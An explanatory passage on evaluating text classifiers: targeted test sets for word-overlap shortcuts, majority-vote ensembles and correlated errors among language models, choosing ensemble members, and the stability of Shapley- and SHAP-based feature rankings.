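Suppose a publisher wants to check automatically whether each sentence in a summary follows from the article. Two classifiers, A and B, both score 84% on a standard inference test. The publisher suspects that they may rely on word overlap and writes 400 new pairs in which the article contains every word of the summary sentence. In half of them the summary follows from the article, and in half it doesn't. These results are invented:

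| Evidence | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 84% | 84% |
| Probe for which noun is the subject | 92% | 91% |
| Words with the highest attributions | mostly shared words | mostly shared words |
| New pairs where the summary follows | 98% | 94% |
| New pairs where it does not | 12% | 52% |

The probe results should not affect this choice. Both classifiers encode the subject, but A evidently makes little use of it. The attributions don't help choose between the classifiers either, since a model that handles these sentences properly also has to use the shared words.

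Among the new pairs, B makes 40 fewer mistakes than A for every 100 that are misleading, and 4 more for every 100 where overlap gives the right answer, so A would be the better choice only if the helpful pairs were more than ten times as common as the misleading ones. In MNLI's training data they are about eight times as common. A standard test can therefore give both classifiers the same score, because the two effects would nearly cancel and both kinds of pair are rare.

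The publisher should then count how often each kind of pair occurs in its own summaries. If helpful pairs are three times as common as misleading ones, A would make 94 mistakes in 400 pairs and B would make 66. With 200 pairs of each kind, the 40-point difference is uncertain by about 8 points either way, too little to change the conclusion. The 4-point difference is uncertain by about 4 points, so the break-even ratio of ten is only a rough guide.

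A targeted test set works better than an attribution or a probe when people can name the suspected shortcut, write natural examples where it gives the wrong answer, and be sure of the right label. It measures the behaviour they care about and works on models whose internals they can't see. Explanations are more useful earlier, when nobody knows what to test. In the newsgroup experiment, for example, once the highlighted words show that the classifier uses authors' names, a developer can remove the names from the test messages and measure how far accuracy falls.

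The test set should cover several kinds of sentence. Some copies of BERT got over 70% of the preposition pairs right, but none got more than 4% of the passive ones, so a test without passives would have made them look far better than they were. The publisher also needs to test the exact copy it will use, because retraining the same model could produce a very different result. If it trains 20 copies and keeps the one that does best on the new pairs, part of that copy's lead will be luck, so a fresh set of pairs will give a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

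If A and B had done equally well on the new pairs, it could be reasonable to choose the one with the more readable design, especially if editors have to check individual decisions. If both had done badly, retraining them with more pairs of this kind would matter more than choosing between them. Similar retraining largely fixed BERT's failures on HANS.

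## Combining models in an ensemble

If two classifiers have similar scores, the publisher could add a third and take the majority vote of all three instead of choosing one. Whether this ensemble does better than its members depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

### Three models and a majority vote

Suppose three models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Other patterns of error give very different results:

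| Where the errors fall | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| Two models at a time err together, each pair on a different 10% of the questions | 70% |
| All three err on the same 20% of the questions | 80% |
| Errors are independent | 89.6% |
| No two models err on the same question | 100% |

Models that rely on the same shortcut tend to make the same errors. Suppose a shortcut misleads each of three models on 10% of the questions, and each model also makes random mistakes on a ninth of the rest, so each is 80% accurate. If all three use the same shortcut, they are all wrong on the same 10%, and their majority vote is right 86.9% of the time. If they use three different shortcuts that mislead them on different questions, the vote is right 91.3% of the time. Each model is equally accurate in both cases, so the improvement comes from the models relying on different features.

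When the models share the shortcut, adding more models of the same kind could not raise accuracy above 90%. Replacing one of the three with a model that avoids the shortcut would not help on the misleading questions either, because the other two would outvote it.

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, which averaged 1% accuracy on the misleading passive sentences. A majority vote can be right about a sentence pair only if at least half of the copies are right, so a vote among all 100 could get at most about 2% of these pairs right.

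### How often models share errors

When a question has more than two options, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, so researchers also measure how often they choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

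Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on errors, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

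In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models make the same mistakes.

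Shared errors only partly explain this result. The vote gave Gemini the same weight as a model with 57.7% accuracy. It still beat 11 of its 15 members and scored almost ten points above their average accuracy of 74.6%. Fifteen models of that average accuracy with independent errors would have reached about 98%, so shared errors did lower the ensemble's accuracy a great deal. But the main lesson is that an equal vote is risky when one member is known to be much better than most of the others.

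At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answers, but it is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Other results suggest that models share only some of their failures. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, gave five models 500 everyday calculations and checked their answers against those from the Omni Calculator website. The models got 45% to 63% right. They often failed on the same calculations, with correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65, but they differed in the types of mistakes they made.

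Five models calculated what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Two gave the right balance, $53,892.27, and the other three gave three different wrong ones. The most common answer was therefore right even though most of the models were wrong. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it explains why ensembles may work better on questions with many possible answers than on yes-or-no questions.

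High correlations between models' errors can also be misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so the errors of any two forecasters have the outcome in common. If half of the events happened, the outcomes would have a variance of 1/4. Two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would each have a forecast variance of 1/12, and their errors would have a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence about whether the three models share weaknesses.

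### How much a second opinion adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. They used five open-weight models with two prompts each, which made ten judges, and found an average error correlation ρ of 0.206. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

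This number describes how much statistical information the ten judges provide together. It does not mean that three or four judges could replace them, and it does not predict the accuracy of a vote.

They also tested newer and more accurate judges. These are the results for three groups, on 400 pairs of responses from a dataset called RewardBench and 300 from one called PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Judges | Error correlation, RewardBench | Effective number, RewardBench | Accuracy of vote, RewardBench | Accuracy of vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
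|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three frontier judges come from different companies, yet they shared more of their errors than the open-weight judges did. Using models from different providers therefore does not guarantee independent judgments.

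Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent, but the vote of the three frontier judges was still more accurate on RewardBench. Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that the mixed group was the most accurate, but their results support this only for PKU-SafeRLHF, where it led the open-weight group by only seven pairs out of 300.

They also found that the amount of correlation doesn't fully describe how models fail. If a small group of judges fails on the same inputs, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. For example, when the three 80% models make identical errors, the correlation between any two models' errors is 1, and the vote is right 80% of the time. When they err exactly two at a time, the correlation drops to 0.375, but the vote is right only 70% of the time.

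### Selecting members by their errors

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study how best to choose a few models from a larger pool to answer true-or-false questions. They prove that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. If errors are correlated, a less accurate model may contribute more.

To describe shared errors, they use a Gaussian copula, which links the models through a common factor U for each question:

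Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

Here ξ_j is a random part specific to model j, and both U and ξ_j follow a standard normal distribution. Model j makes an error when Z_j falls below a threshold set by its accuracy. A very low U means a hard question, which most models get wrong together. If every model has accuracy α, the error of the ensemble can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

however many models it includes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For models with 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.55, the average correlation that Turkmen and colleagues estimated on medical questions, the minimum error is 12.8%. An unlimited number of such models would therefore do worse than three 80% models with independent errors, which have an error rate of 10.4%.

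The copula explains why adding models stops helping, but the selection method itself works from counts. It needs a set of labelled questions that every candidate has answered. It starts with the model whose answers are most informative about the correct labels, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most further information. If errors don't depend on whether the correct label is true or false, the gain from adding model j to the chosen set S is

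gain = I(Y; X_j) − I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)

where I is mutual information, Y is the correct label, X stands for answers and E for errors. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises giving the same answers as the models already chosen. The third rewards any dependence between errors, including a tendency to err on different questions. For a second 80% model added to a first, the terms are, in bits:

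| Errors of the two models | Accuracy | Repetition | Dependence of errors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.28 | −1.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Independent | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Never on the same question | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The researchers combine the chosen models by looking up which label was more often correct in the labelled data for each pattern of answers, rather than by taking a simple majority.

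In one run on the medical questions, the method first picked GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then models from three other developers. When models were chosen by accuracy alone, the first four were all from OpenAI. Five-model ensembles had an average error of 16.3% when chosen by the method and 17.0% when chosen by accuracy alone.

The improvement over a single model is also small. GPT-5-chat alone had an error of 16.9% in that run, so the five most accurate models together were no better than the best one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, six models chosen by the method had an average error of 14.1%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone in one run. With all 13 models, the error rose to about 17.1%. Thirteen true-or-false answers can form 8,192 patterns, but the researchers had only 8,000 labelled examples to learn what each pattern meant.

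### Explanations and probes as a guide to selection

Counting errors reveals only the failures that occur in the labelled data. An ordinary inference test set contains few sentence pairs in which word overlap misleads, so three models that all rely on overlap might seem to make fairly independent errors. Attribution or probing could in principle reveal this shared reliance earlier.

There is little direct evidence that choosing ensemble members by their attributions or probe results works better than choosing them by counting errors. Kim and colleagues, Turkmen and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues all measured errors, and none of them used attributions or probes for this. They also didn't test ensembles that combine a language model with a classifier built on hand-made linguistic features, such as sentence length or the number of passive verbs. Such a classifier can't use anything outside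 its list of features, so it might well make different mistakes from the language model, but it might also be too inaccurate to improve the vote.

Attributions and probes may not be enough for choosing which models to combine. In the publisher's example, classifiers A and B had similar probe scores and attributions but made different errors. Models that rely on different words can also make the same errors. If one sentiment model relies on ratings and another on adjectives, both may misclassify "Wonderful. 10 out of 10 for putting me to sleep."

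Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried another way to predict shared failures without counting errors. They compared the texts that 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, the distance between two texts is

distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

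Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If compressing them together takes 150 bytes, they share many patterns, and the distance is (150 − 100) / 120 ≈ 0.42. The distance rises to 1 if compressing them together takes 220 bytes, because they then share no patterns that the program can use. To remove the effect of which characters the texts contain, the researchers adjusted for the distances between versions of the texts with their bytes shuffled.

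Pairs of models with more distant texts tended to share fewer errors on ten separate benchmarks. The rank correlation between text distance and shared errors averaged −0.216 and was negative on every benchmark, after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their texts. The measure of shared errors also accounted for some wrong answers being more likely to be chosen than others.

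This suggests that a developer could look for complementary models without labelled questions, but the relationship is too weak to predict much about a particular pair. The main analysis doesn't adjust for provider or architecture, so the distances may partly reflect which models are related. Tieman and Markou tested pairs, and a pair that shares fewer errors doesn't necessarily make a more accurate ensemble. Their measure also doesn't show which input features the models rely on.

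### Explaining an average and explaining a vote

Once several models make a prediction together, the thing to explain is their combined output. This is simple for Shapley values if the ensemble averages its members' scores. Shapley values satisfy linearity, so a word's value for the average is the average of its values for the members:

φᵢ((f₁ + f₂ + f₃) / 3) = (φᵢ(f₁) + φᵢ(f₂) + φᵢ(f₃)) / 3

For example, the sentiment model that scored "not good" at −0.6 had Shapley values of −0.7 for "not" and 0.1 for "good". Suppose a second model adds −0.2 for "not" and 0.6 for "good", for a score of 0.4. The average score is −0.1, and the average values are −0.45 for "not" and 0.35 for "good", which also add up to −0.1. These values correctly explain the combined score, although neither model gives "good" a value of 0.35.

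Averaging the members' Shapley values explains the ensemble's prediction only if the members use the same baseline and the same units of text. If they split words into different tokens, the developer has to calculate the values for whole words. The developer must also calculate them for the quantity that the ensemble averages. If it averages probabilities, then averaging Shapley values for the models' scores before softmax will not explain the result.

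The rule doesn't hold for a majority vote because the vote isn't a linear combination of its members' outputs. Suppose a film review contains "wonderful" and "moving". One model outputs 1 (positive) only if "wonderful" is present, and the other two only if "moving" is present. All three output 0 for an empty text.

| | "wonderful" | "moving" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for model 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values for model 2 | 0 | 1 |
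| Shapley values for model 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley values for the vote | 0 | 1 |

"Wonderful" has no effect on the vote, because models 2 and 3 always agree and outvote model 1. The average still gives the word a third of the credit.

A vote can also create an interaction that none of the members has. If model 3 always answers 0, the vote is positive only when both words are present. Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/2 for the vote, but its values for the members average 1/3. To explain a vote correctly, a developer has to treat it as a single model, running every member on each altered text and recording the majority answer.

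### Rankings when equally good models disagree

People also average attributions when only one model makes the prediction, to deal with a different problem. If two input features are correlated, equally accurate models may disagree about which is more important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that in this situation no ranking of the features can have three properties at once:

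- It is faithful if it ranks one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, without ties. (This differs from the completeness of an attribution, which concerns whether the scores add up.)

To prove this, suppose income matters more than debt in one model and less in another. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the model in which debt matters more.

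The argument is valid and almost follows from the definitions, so its value depends on whether its main assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues assume the "Rashomon property", which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. Their formal definition doesn't require the two models to be equally good, but the theorem matters little in practice if one is clearly worse.

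Correlation alone doesn't guarantee such disagreement, although the researchers state in the preprint's subtitle that the impossibility holds "under collinearity". They explain elsewhere in the preprint that the features also need to be similarly important. In their synthetic credit data, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98, yet none of the retrained models reversed their order.

One study found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its tests mostly used tables of numbers and a type of model built from decision trees. A dataset counted as unstable if retraining changed the importance order of even one pair of correlated features in more than 10% of 20 models, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of importance rankings are unreliable.

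The work is a preprint by independent researchers, who checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions fit a particular model. The central theorem needs only the Rashomon property, but many of the results about the size of the problem and the proposed solution also depend on assumptions about how models divide importance between features.

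They acknowledge that their evidence on language models is preliminary. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five times and ranked the words in ten sentences by how much attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, including "not" and "bad". Attention is a noisy measure of importance, and five runs of one small model are weak evidence of how stable SHAP rankings would be for a current language model.

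### What an averaged ranking describes

DASH, the proposed solution, trains several models with different random seeds and averages the absolute values of their SHAP scores. Suppose one model gives income an importance of 0.6 and debt 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Both averages are 0.4, so DASH reports a tie. The ranking is stable because it allows ties instead of ordering every pair of features.

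The exact tie in this example depends on the two models being mirror images. With an ordinary set of retrained models, the averages will almost never be exactly equal, so researchers need a statistical test to decide when to call them tied.

For features that do differ in importance, Caraker and colleagues estimate how many models are needed to put two of them in the right order 95% of the time:

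M ≥ 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

Δ is the difference between their average importances, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If Δ is a fifth of σ, the ensemble needs 68 models. Training that many is practical for small models on tabular data, but very expensive for large language models.

The average describes what this training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist who wants to know which features predict repayment. It need not describe any individual model, and in the example neither model relies equally on income and debt. Caraker and colleagues make the same distinction between explaining one model and explaining a population of models.

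DASH doesn't explain the output of an ensemble, because it discards the signs of SHAP scores. If a feature has a SHAP score of 0.3 in one model and −0.3 in another, it contributes nothing to their average output, but DASH gives it an importance of 0.3. A lender that averages its models' outputs should average the signed scores instead.

The distinction matters most when someone wants a reason for a decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan decisions and found that the main reason for refusal differed between 25 models for 43.2% of refused applicants. DASH gave every applicant a stable main reason. But if the lender used only one of those models, the stable reason might not be the one that led to the refusal. An averaged explanation could therefore fail Regulation B's accuracy requirement, even though it would remain stable after retraining. To explain a particular model, the researchers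 recommend reporting its own SHAP values alongside the DASH ranking, with a warning that the SHAP values may be unstable.
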